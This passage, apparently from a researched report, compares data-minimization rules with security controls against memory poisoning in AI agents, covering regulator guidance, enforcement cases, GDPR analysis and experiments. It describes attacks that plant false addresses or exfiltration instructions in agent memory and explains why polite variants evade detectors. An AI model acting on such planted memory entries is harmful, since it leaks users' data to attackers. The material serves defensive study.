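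The AEPD also treats minimization and poisoning separately in its list of threats. It classifies excessive retention and poor separation of memories as threats from authorized processing, meaning the organization's own handling of data. It classifies memory poisoning, a form of prompt injection, as a threat from unauthorized processing. The AEPD distinguishes poisoning from illicit access to memory, where the attacker wants to extract data. Shorter retention mainly guards against extraction.

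The AEPD's guide suggests that organizations or users should be able to switch off persistent memory, if necessary only for high-risk subtasks. The aim can be to avoid storing personal data that later processing will not need, or "to prevent the persistence of malicious injections". The AEPD adds that telling the agent to ignore its stored information is not the same as switching storage off.

This should work in principle, since an agent that stores nothing has no poisoned memory to load in a later session. In the contract example, the employer could switch memory off whenever the assistant reads email from outside the company. The assistant would then forget the false address when the session ended, but it would also forget every genuine change of address. This reasoning applies only if memory is completely off. An agent that stores less might still store the false address, because the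 attack needs just one short line.

Other measures in the guide deal with the content of memory or its influence on the agent. For sanitization, the AEPD recommends automatically checking for harmful content, expiring unused or outdated entries, checking for consistency and deleting unnecessary credentials. A consistency check might show that memory holds two addresses for the colleague, but it could not show which one is real.

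The AEPD also wants organizations to be able to exclude a user's memory from certain steps, such as the choice of tools or a final decision. It recommends human approval before irreversible actions, including sending messages and making payments. Such approval could stop the contract from going out even after the assistant has stored and retrieved the false address, provided the employee checks the address before approving.

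The AEPD applies minimization to single operations as well as to whole tasks. A system that answers email automatically does not need the recipient's name to check a message's syntax, and does not need to analyze the content to send it. This protects privacy but might also remove a safeguard, because a sending step without access to the content cannot detect that a confidential contract is going to an unfamiliar address.

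The AEPD's guide also calls for more records in some places. It recommends tracing where data came from, when the agent obtained it, and who changed or used it. Logs make this possible, but the AEPD warns that they can turn into surveillance of the agent's users. It therefore advises that components shared by several activities, such as the language model, log only the origin and type of each request. Each activity can keep the request's content in its own log.

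apd.cat's *1 call from an AI agent = 1 new data output* describes a follow-up in which the AEPD repeated its advice on separate memories, strict retention periods and sanitization. The AEPD also said that organizations need to trace personal data in prompts and intermediate steps to answer people's requests to see, correct or erase it.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, adopted guidelines on web scraping for generative AI on July 7, 2026, and opened them for consultation, according to the law firm Reed Smith. The guidelines cover data collected from the web, not what an agent stores between sessions. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority has a model governance framework for agentic AI, which the AEPD cites as an example for organizations adapting their own rules.

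### OWASP's entry on memory and context poisoning

OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications (2025), a list of the most critical security risks for agents, includes memory and context poisoning as entry ASI06. OWASP worked with more than 100 experts on the list and published it on December 9, 2025. Organizations follow it voluntarily.

In OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), the entry's co-lead explains that the main concern is persistence. The co-lead's example is MemoryTrap, a vulnerability that the co-lead and other Cisco researchers found in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The attack begins when a developer copies a code repository and the agent suggests installing missing packages. Once the developer approves, the attacker's payload reaches the agent's persistent memory and the settings for its hooks, which are scripts that can affect every interaction.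 The payload also influences the system prompt. The effects last across sessions, projects and restarts.

After Cisco disclosed the problem, Anthropic removed user memories from the system prompt in version 2.1.50 of Claude Code. The change gave stored text less authority but did not reduce how much was stored. This fits Das and colleagues' explanation that poisoned text gains influence when it moves from a tool's output into the system prompt. A rule against storing unnecessary personal data might not have caught the payload, because instructions to an agent need not contain personal data.

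Two security companies summarize the controls for OWASP's ASI06 entry. Aikido lists separating memory, filtering content before the agent takes it in, tracking provenance and expiring suspicious memory entries. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI06* gives a similar list that includes decay of unverified memory entries and human review when the agent recalls something high-risk.

The expiry rules in these lists remove data for different reasons than retention limits in privacy law do. Storage limitation depends on whether the purpose still requires the data, not on whether the data is true. The ASI06 controls target entries that look suspicious or that nobody has verified. If the employee writes to the colleague every week, there is still a purpose for keeping an address, so storage limitation might never remove the false one. A rule for unverified entries would remove it unless someone had confirmed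 it, but the system can apply that rule only if it keeps provenance records that show which entries are unverified.

Y-Security's *AI Agent Security Cheat Sheet*, a copy of an OWASP document, recommends expiration and size limits for agent memory in general, along with validating data before storage and isolating users and sessions from one another. The expiration and size limits are closer to data minimization than the controls for suspicious entries, because they reduce how much an agent holds. RAND's *Memory Management, Delete When Able, Encrypt or Purge Stored Prompts and Results* gives similar advice in its title.

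Developers have also built a free tool to address the ASI06 threats. Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* describes how the tool classifies entries by source and takes snapshots so that an operator can restore an earlier state of the memory. The tool's benchmark contains 40 hand-selected attack payloads, far fewer than the cases in MPBench. NIST, the US standards institute, also hosts slides about OWASP's work on agents on its website, but they are not NIST guidance.

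### AWS and Microsoft

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a memory service for agents and publishes voluntary guidance on securing it. AWS's *Secure agent memory and state* describes five maturity levels. Agents at the lowest level share an unencrypted memory and write to it without checks, while operators at the highest level regularly simulate poisoning attacks. Personal data filtering appears at the third level, but no level includes a retention limit.

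AWS is especially concerned about poisoned memory spreading between users and agents. If every agent reads from the same pool, one bad write can affect them all. AWS's *AGENTSEC01-BP01 Implement memory isolation and integrity controls* therefore recommends dividing memory by session, user, tenant (a customer that shares the system with others), agent or group. Access rules outside the model then block an agent from partitions it isn't allowed to use, even if it requests one by mistake. Developers can still choose to share some memory, such as product information that every support agent needs.

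The AEPD recommends much the same separation, but AWS's reason for it is to keep poisoned data in the partition it entered. Separating memory by user should stop MINJA, which relied on all users sharing one memory. It would not help in the contract example, where the poisoned entry is in the victim's own memory. Separating memory by session would help there, but the assistant would then remember nothing between sessions.

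AWS also recommends signing sensitive entries. When the system writes an entry, it uses a secret key to compute a short code, known as an HMAC, from the content. It computes the code again when it reads the entry, and a mismatch means the entry has changed. Signing catches only changes that bypass the normal writing process, although AWS presents it as a way to catch poisoning attempts. In the contract example, the assistant itself writes the false address, so the signature would be valid.

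AWS's memory service marks outdated records as invalid instead of deleting them, so that investigators can reconstruct every change. Operators can also set an expiry time for stored events, and AWS tells them to match it to their data retention requirements. AWS does not present expiry as a defense against poisoning.

AWS's *AGENTSEC01-BP02 Validate and sanitize memory inputs* warns against relying on privacy filters for security. The built-in memory strategies filter personally identifiable information out of long-term records by default, but AWS says customers must add their own defenses against injection. For example, a planted instruction to upload every exported file to a certain server contains no personal data for a privacy filter to remove. A filter that removed all email addresses would stop a planted false address, but the assistant would lose the real ones too.

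AWS advises customers to check every route into memory: user input, tool outputs, messages from other agents, and consolidation, in which the system summarizes or merges stored records. It recommends three layers of checks. The first rejects data in the wrong format, the second looks for injections and forbidden topics, and the third checks that an entry fits the current task. Ambiguous entries go to a human reviewer with a record of the agent, session, time and source.

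The false address would probably pass the first two layers because it is well-formed and appears in an ordinary sentence. The third layer might stop it if the developer had decided that summarizing an inbox does not include updating contacts. This check resembles purpose limitation, although AWS describes it as a way to flag anomalies.

Microsoft's guidance on agent memory combines privacy and security in one check before the agent writes to memory. The check blocks credentials, payment data, government IDs and known malicious patterns. Sensitive facts about a person's health, race, religion or politics may enter memory only if the user explicitly provided them. General data, such as preferences and tasks, may enter with standard safeguards and only for the service's purposes.

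Judged by its content alone, the colleague's address would probably count as general data and get into memory. Microsoft's guidance also advises confirming that the user intends a memory to be created and avoiding automatic memories from untrusted sources. This rule would be more effective against the address because it depends on where the address came from, whether or not the assistant needs it.

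Microsoft recommends treating memory as possible context, not established truth, and checking it again at retrieval for relevance, age and malicious content. It also gives a security reason for holding less: storing more sensitive data increases the attack surface and makes deletion and correction more complex.

### Controls that reduce data and controls that add records

Expiry, size limits, write filters and switching memory off all reduce what an agent holds. Separation limits how much any one session can reach, but it does not necessarily reduce the total and may increase it if two partitions need the same fact. Provenance labels, logs, snapshots and version histories add records. Microsoft acknowledges that organizations must balance logging against data minimization. This conflict gets worse when they delete entries.

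The security guidance assumes some attacks will succeed, so it relies more on added records that let investigators trace them. The privacy guidance also calls for traceability, but mainly so that organizations can show compliance and respond to people's requests about their data.

| Body | Date | Status | Memory control | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICO | January 2026 | Early thinking, not guidance | Access to personal data only with a justifiable reason | Data minimization |
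| AEPD | February 2026 | Guidance, not a ruling | Separate memories, strict retention, sanitization | Minimization, less profiling, people's data rights |
| AEPD | February 2026 | Guidance, not a ruling | Switching memory off for high-risk subtasks | Avoiding irrelevant personal data or persistent injections |
| OWASP's ASI06, as Aikido summarizes it | December 2025 | Voluntary | Separation, filtering, provenance, expiry of suspicious entries | Preventing memory poisoning |
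| AWS | Undated | Voluntary | Partitions, signatures, version history | Containing poison, detecting tampering, investigating attacks |
| AWS | Undated | Voluntary | Expiry of stored events | Data retention requirements |
| Microsoft | Undated | Voluntary | Confirmed writes, provenance, isolation, history for rollback | Limiting both poisoning and disclosure |

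## What has privacy enforcement required, and does the law reach a poisoned memory?

Regulators have acted against companies for keeping too much personal data, but a search on December 5, 2026 found no enforcement action over a poisoned agent memory. The closest cases involve data that a company kept too long, used without limits or lost to theft. Whether the same laws cover a memory that an attacker has altered depends mostly on how they define personal data and a breach, and the answer varies between poisoned entries.

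### Amazon kept Alexa's recordings indefinitely

The case closest to agent memory concerns Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. In May 2023, the US Justice Department sued Amazon on behalf of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the country's consumer protection agency. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2023), Alexa saved an audio recording and a written transcript of each request. By default, Amazon kept both forever, even when nobody had used the account for years.

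More than 800,000 children under 13 had their own Alexa profiles, and US law forbids companies to keep children's data longer than its purpose reasonably requires. Amazon also saved "memories", which were things children had told Alexa to remember. These resemble the explicit list of memories that some agents keep today, although the FTC's argument about retention concerned the voice recordings.

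Amazon said it kept the recordings to respond to commands, let parents review them and improve speech recognition. The FTC answered that responding to a command takes a few seconds, and that neither of the other purposes requires keeping the recordings forever. An employer that keeps everything its assistant has noted, in case some of it proves useful, would have to answer the same argument.

Amazon also failed to fully delete data when users asked. Until mid-2019, it deleted the audio of a recording but kept the transcript and went on using it to improve its products. Some location data remained in secondary storage after deletion requests. Amazon discovered this in February 2018, wrongly treated it as fixed that October, and was still finding deletion errors in early 2022.

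Amazon agreed to pay a $25 million civil penalty and to delete child profiles that had gone unused for 18 months, unless a parent asked to keep them, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Amazon Agrees to Injunctive Relief and $25 Million Civil Penalty*. The settlement terms the FTC announced also barred Amazon from using data covered by a deletion request to create or improve any "data product". In the FTC's *Amazon Proposed Stipulated Order*, that term includes data inferred from the recordings. A similar rule for agents would cover more than a rule limited to transcripts, because many memory systems store conclusions drawn from a conversation instead of the conversation itself.

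### Old records made three breaches worse

In early 2020, a hacker stole personal data on millions of people from Blackbaud, a US company that stores data for nonprofits, healthcare organizations and others. The hacker logged in to one customer's database, moved from there into other customers' data and went unnoticed for three months. Blackbaud paid a 24 Bitcoin ransom, then worth about $250,000, but never verified that the hacker had deleted the data. According to the FTC, the company had kept data far longer than necessary, including former customers' data.

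In its case against Blackbaud, the FTC brought its first standalone unfairness claim over a failure to enforce reasonable data retention practices, according to Arnold & Porter's *FTC Aims To Settle Charges With Blackbaud Over 2020 Data Breach* (2024). The final order, announced in May 2024 (FTC, 2024), requires Blackbaud to delete data it no longer needs for its services, follow a retention schedule and run a comprehensive security program.

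Illuminate Education, which makes software for schools, lost the data of more than 10.1 million students in a breach that began in December 2021. The intruder used an access key belonging to an employee who had left in April 2018, and spent 13 days in the company's cloud systems. The stolen data included disabilities, disciplinary incidents and whether a student was homeless. Some of it dated from about 2011 to 2013 and came from a New York school district that was no longer a customer. Other records came from an Illinois district that had never used the product.

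The FTC's *In the Matter of Illuminate Education, Inc., Complaint* alleges that poor retention practices "further exacerbated the severity of the breach". Illuminate had no retention policy until March 2022. It also had no complete map of the data it held, which slowed its warnings to schools. In October 2023 it was still identifying affected students, nearly 387,000 of them. Unlike in the Blackbaud case, the FTC did not charge retention separately but listed it among the failures that together made the company's security unfair.

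The FTC finalized the settlement on June 5, 2026, after strengthening its minimization terms in response to public comments, according to *FTC Finalizes Settlement with Illuminate Education* (2026) by EPIC, a privacy group that submitted some of the comments. The FTC's *In the Matter of Illuminate Education, Inc., Decision and Order* gives Illuminate 90 days to delete personal information that it doesn't reasonably need and that its customers haven't asked it to keep. Illuminate must also stop collecting such information. Its public retention schedule must state why it holds each kind of data, the business need for keeping it, and when it will delete it.

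A French case directly applied the GDPR's storage limitation principle. In October 2024, an attacker gained access to data on 24 million subscriber contracts at the telecom companies Free Mobile and Free, including some bank account numbers. In January 2026, France's data protection authority, CNIL, fined Free Mobile €27 million and Free €15 million. In *Data breach* (2026), CNIL faults both companies for weak authentication on staff's remote-work connections and for ineffective detection of unusual behavior.

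Free Mobile had also failed to sort and delete the data of former subscribers. According to Mondaq, it still held data on more than 15 million contracts that had ended over five years earlier, 3 million of them over ten years earlier. CNIL found that this violated Article 5(1)(e) and gave the company six months to finish the purge. Free Mobile may keep for ten years the data that accounting law requires. CNIL did not publish a separate amount for the retention violation, and the amount can't be inferred from Free Mobile's larger fine, because CNIL also considered what each company could afford.

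### Schrems v Meta: no unlimited use for advertising

Minimization can limit what a company does with data even when nobody has stolen any. In 2018, Meta required Facebook users to accept new terms. Maximilian Schrems, a privacy activist, accepted them and afterward regularly received ads aimed at gay people (SCL, *Court of Justice rules in another case brought by Max Schrems*, 2024). Schrems sued in Austria, whose Supreme Court asked the EU Court of Justice how to interpret the GDPR.

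In *Case C-446/21, Schrems (Disclosure of data to the general public)* (2024), the CJEU held that data minimization forbids a platform from using everything it knows about a person to target advertisements, without limits on the data's age or type. This applies whether the data came from the user or from others, and whether the company collected it on or off the platform. The court imposed no fine and set no maximum period. PPC Land notes that the Austrian courts still had to apply the ruling to Meta's conduct.

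An assistant that draws on years of a user's email for every task would raise a similar question, because it would also use data of every type and age. But the ruling concerns advertising, and an employer could argue that a work assistant needs context more than an advertiser does.

### Actions on AI in late 2026

Recent actions on AI deal with what companies do with people's conversations, or what staff type into chatbots. On December 4, 2026, Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises many large technology companies for the EU, published its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools*. Several companies had planned to train models on private messages that their agents could reach, and the regulator got them to commit not to. It also said that people who write to someone with an agent are unlikely to know that the agent may process their data. The colleague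 in the contract example is in this position. The statement does not mention poisoning.

On November 17, 2026, Belgium's Autorité de protection des données announced in *L’APD ordonnne à une application « Chatbot » de se conformer au RGPD* that it had reprimanded the company behind an app used to create personalized chatbots and given it four months to comply with the GDPR. The company could train its model on ordinary conversations, but it needed explicit consent for sensitive ones, such as those about health, and had not obtained it. If it misses the deadline, the penalty is €1,000 per day for each violation.

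Denmark's privacy regulator, Datatilsynet, has received many breach reports about employees who put citizens' data into public AI tools against their organization's rules. In *Skærpet fokus på utilsigtet brug af personoplysninger i AI* (2026), the regulator concludes that internal guidelines alone are often not enough and says it will look for technical measures and checks that those measures work. The same reasoning could apply to an employer whose only protection is a line in the system prompt telling the agent not to save anything from outside emails. Pulipaka and colleagues found that such instructions often failed on some models.

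The FTC has also issued subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic over safety incidents, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. A subpoena demands information and is not a finding that anyone broke the law. The latest penalties on CNIL's *Sanctions* page, from August to October 2026, concern matters such as cookies, a hospital's security and Uber's automated decisions about drivers.

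### What cases about theft can show about poisoning

In terms of the chain from the first section, deleting old records would have reduced the loss in the three breaches. If Illuminate had deleted the New York records from 2011 to 2013, for example, the intruder could not have stolen them. But deletion would probably not have made an attack less likely, because the thieves entered through weaknesses in logins and access controls. Likewise, deleting old contacts does nothing about a false address that arrives in today's email.

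Of the things kept too long, only the former employee's access key at Illuminate helped an attacker get in. Old passwords in an agent's memory create a similar risk, so there is a good security reason to delete them, although the attacker in the contract example needs no password.

The cases are also limited as precedents. Amazon, Blackbaud and Illuminate all settled, so no court decided whether the FTC's allegations were correct, and Illuminate neither admitted nor denied them. Schrems v Meta is a binding interpretation of the GDPR, but it did not involve an attack.

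Illuminate's case did involve tampering. The intruder changed security settings, reset database passwords and deleted database resources. The company's website had once warned that someone with unauthorized access could change a student's grades. But the injuries the FTC alleged came from exposure of the data, such as identity theft and damage to a student's reputation. The FTC's order also covers tampering, requiring Illuminate to assess the risk of "alteration" every year and to protect the integrity of the data. These duties are part of the security program, and they are closer to a defense against poisoning than the order's deletion terms are.

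### Three poisoned entries and the definition of personal data

Suppose the email assistant belongs to an EU employer, which is the controller, and an attacker has planted three entries in the assistant's memory. One falsely states that the user prefers a certain airline. Another gives the false address for the colleague. The third is an instruction to favor one vendor and names no person.

The GDPR applies only to personal data, which Article 4(1) defines as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". The false preference qualifies because it describes the user whose account holds it. False information can be personal data, since the regulation requires controllers to correct personal data that is inaccurate.

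The false address also qualifies, even if it belongs to the attacker, because the entry lists it as the colleague's and messages meant for the colleague will go there.

The vendor order is harder to fit within the definition of personal data. A company is not a natural person, and recital 14 excludes data about companies, including their names and contact details. If the order is stored in a memory shared by the whole organization, the GDPR's principles probably do not apply to it. The argument for including it is stronger if it is stored in one user's own memory, because it then influences what that user sees and looks like a record of something the user asked for.

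This argument is convincing if the system stored the command as "the user wants this vendor favored", which is a false claim about a person, but much weaker if it stored only the command itself. Memory systems often rewrite what they store, so whether the law applies could depend on how a language model words the entry.

### Is the entry inaccurate?

Because the address is false, the dispute under the accuracy principle would be over which steps to correct it are reasonable. The employer could point out that people often announce new addresses by email, and that few organizations telephone every contact to check. The colleague could reply that asking the user one question takes little effort when the assistant will send contracts to the new address. Under Article 5, accuracy depends on the purpose of the data, which favors the colleague because an address for signed contracts needs more checking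 than one for a newsletter.

The employer might defend the false preference by arguing that the memory accurately records what some document said. That defense works only if the entry includes its source, for example "a web page claimed that the user prefers this airline". Most of the false memories in the experiments would fail this test because the attacker wanted them stored as facts about the user.

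A command to favor a vendor is neither true nor false, so even if it counted as personal data, its only inaccuracy would be the implied claim that the user or employer had given it.

### Is planting it a personal data breach?

Article 4(12) defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the accidental or unlawful destruction, loss, alteration or unauthorized disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorized access to it. A breach therefore doesn't require anyone to steal or read anything. If an intruder broke into a contact list and changed the colleague's address, that would be a breach by alteration. If a poisoned email led to the same change, it would be less clear that a breach had occurred, for two reasons.

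One doubt is whether there was a breach of security. The email arrived through the normal channel and the assistant had permission to update contacts, which suggests there wasn't. If every false statement in an email counted as a breach, so would a careless customer's wrong date of birth, and few cases would be left for the accuracy principle alone. But the attacker deliberately used the assistant's permissions to make a change that the attacker had no right to make. An employee who gives data to an impostor also acts through normal channels with valid permissions, and it would be odd to say that security had held. Calling the attack a breach seems right where the attacker hid instructions in the message to manipulate the agent. It is less certain for a plausible lie without hidden instructions, such as the false address.

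The other doubt is whether adding false data counts as "alteration". If the memory system replaces the colleague's real address with the false one, it has altered stored data and lost the original. If it keeps both addresses, or adds a preference where it had none, the existing data is unchanged. Article 4(12) does not list "addition", so on a narrow reading this would not count. A broader reading treats the record about a person as a whole, so adding an invented allergy to a patient's file alters the file even though every earlier line is intact. The broader reading fits the regulation's aim of protecting people from the consequences of bad data, but none of the cases above settles the point.

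Even if planting the entry counts as a breach, the employer may not have to report it. Article 33 requires a controller to notify the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. A false airline preference might qualify for that exception, but a false address that is about to receive confidential documents probably would not.

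The law applies most clearly at the last step of the attack, when the assistant has sent the contract and the damage has already happened. A contract with names and signatures contains personal data, so sending it to the attacker is an unauthorized disclosure.

### What the security duty adds

Article 32 of the GDPR requires appropriate technical and organizational security measures, given the state of the art, the cost and the risk to people. It mentions the risk of unlawful alteration and the integrity of processing systems. This duty applies before anything goes wrong, so a regulator could find a violation without deciding whether a planted memory entry is a breach.

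An employer can reasonably point out in its defense that no available measure stops every attack. Even the best detector in the MPBench tests missed about a third of poisoning attempts, and CNIL accepted in the Free case that nobody can eliminate all risks. But CNIL still penalized the absence of basic measures that could have made the attack harder. An employer that lets its assistant save anything from any email, with no check or confirmation, is in a similar position now that Spain's regulator and OWASP have published warnings about memory poisoning.

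The duty may also cover the vendor order indirectly. If the same memory holds personal data, an outsider who can write commands into it has compromised the integrity of a system that processes such data. The employer would reply that Article 32 protects people, and that only the company loses money if it buys from the wrong vendor. This reply is strong if the order affects only purchasing, but it fails if the order also makes the assistant send customer data to the vendor.

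| Test | False preference | False address | Vendor order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data, Article 4(1) | Yes | Yes | Probably not, unless the entry attributes it to a user |
| Accuracy, Article 5(1)(d) | Inaccurate if stored as the user's own | Inaccurate, but the employer need only take reasonable steps | Hardly applies to a command |
| Security, Article 32 | Applies, in proportion to the risk | Applies, with a higher risk | Applies at most through the shared system |
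| Breach, Article 4(12) | Unsettled: may count as an addition | Stronger if it replaces the real address | No, unless it leads to the exposure or alteration of personal data |

An employer could therefore delete personal data on schedule and keep the vendor order forever. The deletion terms in the Illuminate order have the same gap, because they cover only information "from or about an individual consumer". To gain any protection against such an entry, an organization would have to apply its limits to everything in the agent's memory, including entries that privacy law doesn't cover.

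US consumer law might offer another way to address the vendor order. Under the FTC Act, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. This test does not depend on whether the stored entry is personal data, so a company could face a claim if a poisoned entry led its poorly protected shopping assistant to steer thousands of customers to a fraudulent seller.

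## Does storing less keep poison out?

An organization can reduce what its agent stores by keeping only what seems useful for later tasks, by keeping shorter entries, or by refusing content from sources it doesn't trust, however useful or short that content is. The first method is the closest to what data minimization requires. All three act on the write step of the chain.

The false address in the contract example is useful and short, so only a source rule gives the assistant a clear reason to leave it out. In experiments, too, source rules stop far more poison than usefulness tests do, but they also block things users want their agents to remember.

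### An email assistant under adaptive attack

In *Trojan Hippo*, Piet, Das and colleagues (2026) tested length limits and source rules on the simulated email assistant from the first section. The assistant can read and search an inbox and send, reply to and forward email. In the attack, one email plants an instruction to leak what the user later says about a sensitive topic, which in these tests was finance, health, legal matters, tax or identity documents.

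A search program wrote the attack emails. It kept a varied pool of candidates, had a language model propose new versions, and ran each version against a fresh copy of the assistant. Another model scored the result from 1 to 10 and explained how to improve the email. The researchers ran this search separately for each topic, memory design and defense, so the attack could adapt to each defense. They assumed the attacker knows the assistant's system prompt, memory design and tools, but not its model's weights.

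After reading the attack email, the assistant went through 100 harmless sessions before the user raised the sensitive topic. The researchers tested each finished attack on four conversations whose names and wording had not appeared in the search. They used five topics, so each attack success rate in the table is based on 20 cases. The model is Gemini 3.1 Pro. The last two columns show how well the assistant did its ordinary tasks when its memory consisted of searchable chunks.

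| What the system stores | Explicit list | Extracted facts (Mem0) | Full history | Searchable chunks | Utility with chunks, arithmetic mean | Utility with chunks, harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, no defense | 85% | 80% | 100% | 85% | 99 | 99 |
| Only the user's messages | not applicable | 10% | 5% | 5% | 89 | 70 |
| Nothing from sessions that read the inbox | 0% | 5% | 0% | 5% | 71 | 0 |
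| Entries of at most 80 characters | 85% | 20% | not applicable | 30% | 89 | 88 |
| Everything, with information-flow control | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 71 | 0 |

With 20 cases, a rate of 5% means the attack succeeded once. An assistant with no memory also leaked data in one of 20 cases, so the remaining 5% may have little to do with memory. A result of 0% is also uncertain. If the cases were independent, an attack that works 14% of the time would fail in all 20 of them in about one of every 20 experiments. The fall from 85% to 5% is far too large to be chance, but 20 cases are too few to rank defenses that score 0%, 5% and 10%.

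Piet and colleagues found that the attack's success rate did not decline steadily as the number of harmless sessions rose to 100. The order of the sessions mattered more. When the researchers shuffled the same 100 sessions 20 times, the success rate with searchable chunks had a standard deviation of 43 percentage points.

### Shorter entries

The attack needs both a condition (the user mentions tax) and an instruction (send the message to this address). When memory is stored as searchable chunks, a limit of 80 characters per chunk tends to separate the two, and the system may retrieve one without the other. In a few samples, the emails that had succeeded without a defense averaged more than five times that length.

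The limit cut the success rate from 85% to 30% with chunks and from 80% to 20% with extracted facts, but the rate stayed at 85% with the explicit list. The adaptive search could produce instructions short enough to fit, and because the whole list is always in the context, even an instruction split across several entries would probably arrive complete. The limit also lowered the assistant's average score on ordinary tasks with the explicit list from 74 to 59.

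The effect also depends on the model. On GPT-5-mini, the same limit reduced the attack's success rate to zero with the explicit list and extracted facts, and to 15% with chunks. But the false address needs no condition or instruction. A line with a colleague's name and a new email address takes about 50 characters, and a limit short enough to exclude it would also exclude every other contact.

### Refusing content by its source

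Systems that store conversations usually store the assistant's replies as well as the user's messages, and the replies can contain an attacker's text. In an example from Piet and colleagues, the user asks for the exact contents of all unread emails, and the assistant's reply, which repeats the attack email in full, is saved to memory. Storing only the user's messages keeps that text out. The researchers could not apply this rule to the explicit list, because the assistant writes its entries and an attacker can get it to write one.

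The other source rule works by session. Once the assistant reads or searches the inbox, the software blocks every memory write until the session ends, including writes of things the user says in that session.

Either rule would probably stop the false address, which appears only in the attacker's email and the assistant's summary. On GPT-5-mini, both rules reduced attack success to zero wherever the researchers could apply them.

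To measure how much the defense impairs ordinary use, Piet and colleagues tested seven kinds of task without an attack. In three, the assistant recalls something the user said in an earlier session, something the user said long ago, or a suggestion of its own. In a fourth, it recalls what the user said in a session where it also read the inbox. In the other three, it sends an email reply that the user dictates, one with details from earlier sessions where it had not read the inbox, or one with details from a session where it had.

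If $u_i$ is the success rate on task $i$, the two averages in the table are:

$$\text{AM} = \frac{u_1 + \dots + u_7}{7} \qquad\qquad \text{HM} = \frac{7}{\frac{1}{u_1} + \dots + \frac{1}{u_7}}$$

The arithmetic mean is the ordinary average. The harmonic mean drops sharply when any one score is low, and it is zero when any score is zero. With chunks, storing only the user's messages left six tasks at 100% but cut recall of the assistant's own suggestions to 25%. The arithmetic mean of these scores is 625/7, or 89, and the harmonic mean is 7/(1/25 + 6/100), or 70. The length limit has the same arithmetic mean, but its harmonic mean is 88 because its losses are spread over several tasks and no task falls below 70%.

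Blocking memory writes once the inbox is open gives a harmonic mean of zero, because the assistant can no longer do the two tasks that depend on what the user said in that session. If an employee read email with the assistant all day, it would remember almost nothing.

Which rule preserves more utility therefore depends on how people use the assistant. The researchers found no public data on this, so they made up three usage profiles. With the weights for a user who mostly asks the assistant to recall things, utility with chunks is about 91 when the system stores nothing from inbox sessions and 87 when it stores only user messages. With the weights for a user who mostly handles email, the figures are about 72 and 90.

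These scores may understate how much the user-message rule hurts performance in the contract example. None of the seven tasks, as Piet and colleagues describe them, requires the assistant to remember a fact that appeared only in an email, such as a colleague's genuine change of address.

### Storing everything and blocking the action

Information-flow control doesn't reduce what the agent stores. The system labels data by source and blocks certain actions once labeled data has entered a session. Piet and colleagues used two labels, tainted and untainted, and four rules that the software around the model enforces:

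1. A session starts untainted and becomes tainted when the assistant reads the inbox or retrieves a tainted memory.
2. A tainted session stays tainted until it ends.
3. Each new memory gets the label of the session that wrote it.
4. In a tainted session, the software blocks every tool that sends email.

They prove that the attack cannot succeed under these rules. For the attack to work, the attacker's instruction must be in the later session's context, and the assistant must send an email in that session. The assistant stored the instruction after reading the inbox, so the memory entry is tainted by rules 1 to 3, and retrieving it taints the later session by rule 1. Rule 4 allows emails only from untainted sessions, so the assistant cannot send the email. This proof doesn't depend on how the model behaves, and the measured success rate was 0% for both models and every memory design.

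Under this policy, the assistant can no longer read an email and then answer it. With chunks, the success rate fell from 100% to 0% for replies that the user dictated, and from 95% to 0% for replies using details from a tainted session. Replies that combined an email with details from untainted sessions still scored 100%, although the policy should block them too, according to the researchers' own description. The policy may therefore block more replies than the table shows.

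The proof covers only the tools that a developer has put on the right lists. In Rehberger's attack on ChatGPT, the data left through an image URL, and a developer who had listed only email tools would have missed it. The rules also leave the poison in memory. In the contract example, they would stop the assistant from sending the contract, but the employee might then ask for the colleague's address, receive the false one and send the contract there themselves.

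### Asking whether a memory is useful

A usefulness test is the most natural way to write data minimization into software, since the legal rule also depends on what the purpose requires. *Adaptive Memory Admission Control for LLM Agents* (2026) describes one such filter, A-MAC. It scores each candidate memory on future usefulness, confidence, novelty, recency and type of content, then adds the scores using weights learned from data. Content type mattered most. A-MAC reached an F1 score of 0.583, where F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of admitted memories that were worth keeping) and recall (the share of memories worth keeping that it admitted). It does not score a memory's potential for harm or the trustworthiness of its source.

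*When Agents Remember Too Much* tested A-MAC against GhostWriter, an attack the paper introduces and illustrates with a colleague's false change of address. The test used 16 attack scenarios, delivered by email or calendar invitation, against five memory agents. Each agent ran on four models and held memories of a simulated working week. Without a defense, nearly all the attacks got into memory, and the activation rate (how often the poison then changed the agent's behavior) averaged about 60%.

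Each attack came in two versions. The direct version gave orders, such as to copy an outside address on all correspondence. The polite version presented the same address as that of a new colleague who was helping with records. PromptArmor, the best detector in the MPBench tests, flagged 85% of the direct versions but only 6% of the polite ones. The filter results below are for the polite versions.

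A-MAC admitted 84% of the poison on average and never less than 54%. In a simpler test, a language model judged, yes or no, whether each memory would be useful later. This admitted about 97% of the poison with GPT-5.4-mini, about 80% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and almost all of it with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Llama 3.1 8B blocked more of the poison but also blocked many legitimate memories.

These results are unsurprising, because an attacker who wants an entry to influence later work will make it relevant to that work, and a false address looks as useful as a true one.

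### Adding source and harm to the test

The usefulness question is the loosest of three policies in AM-Sentry, the defense that *When Agents Remember Too Much* proposes. In the middle policy, a language model scores each candidate from 0 to 1 on usefulness ($u$), trust in the information ($r$), type ($t$) and origin ($o$). Ordinary code then computes two numbers:

$$U = 0.6u + 0.4r \qquad\qquad V = t \times (1 - o)$$

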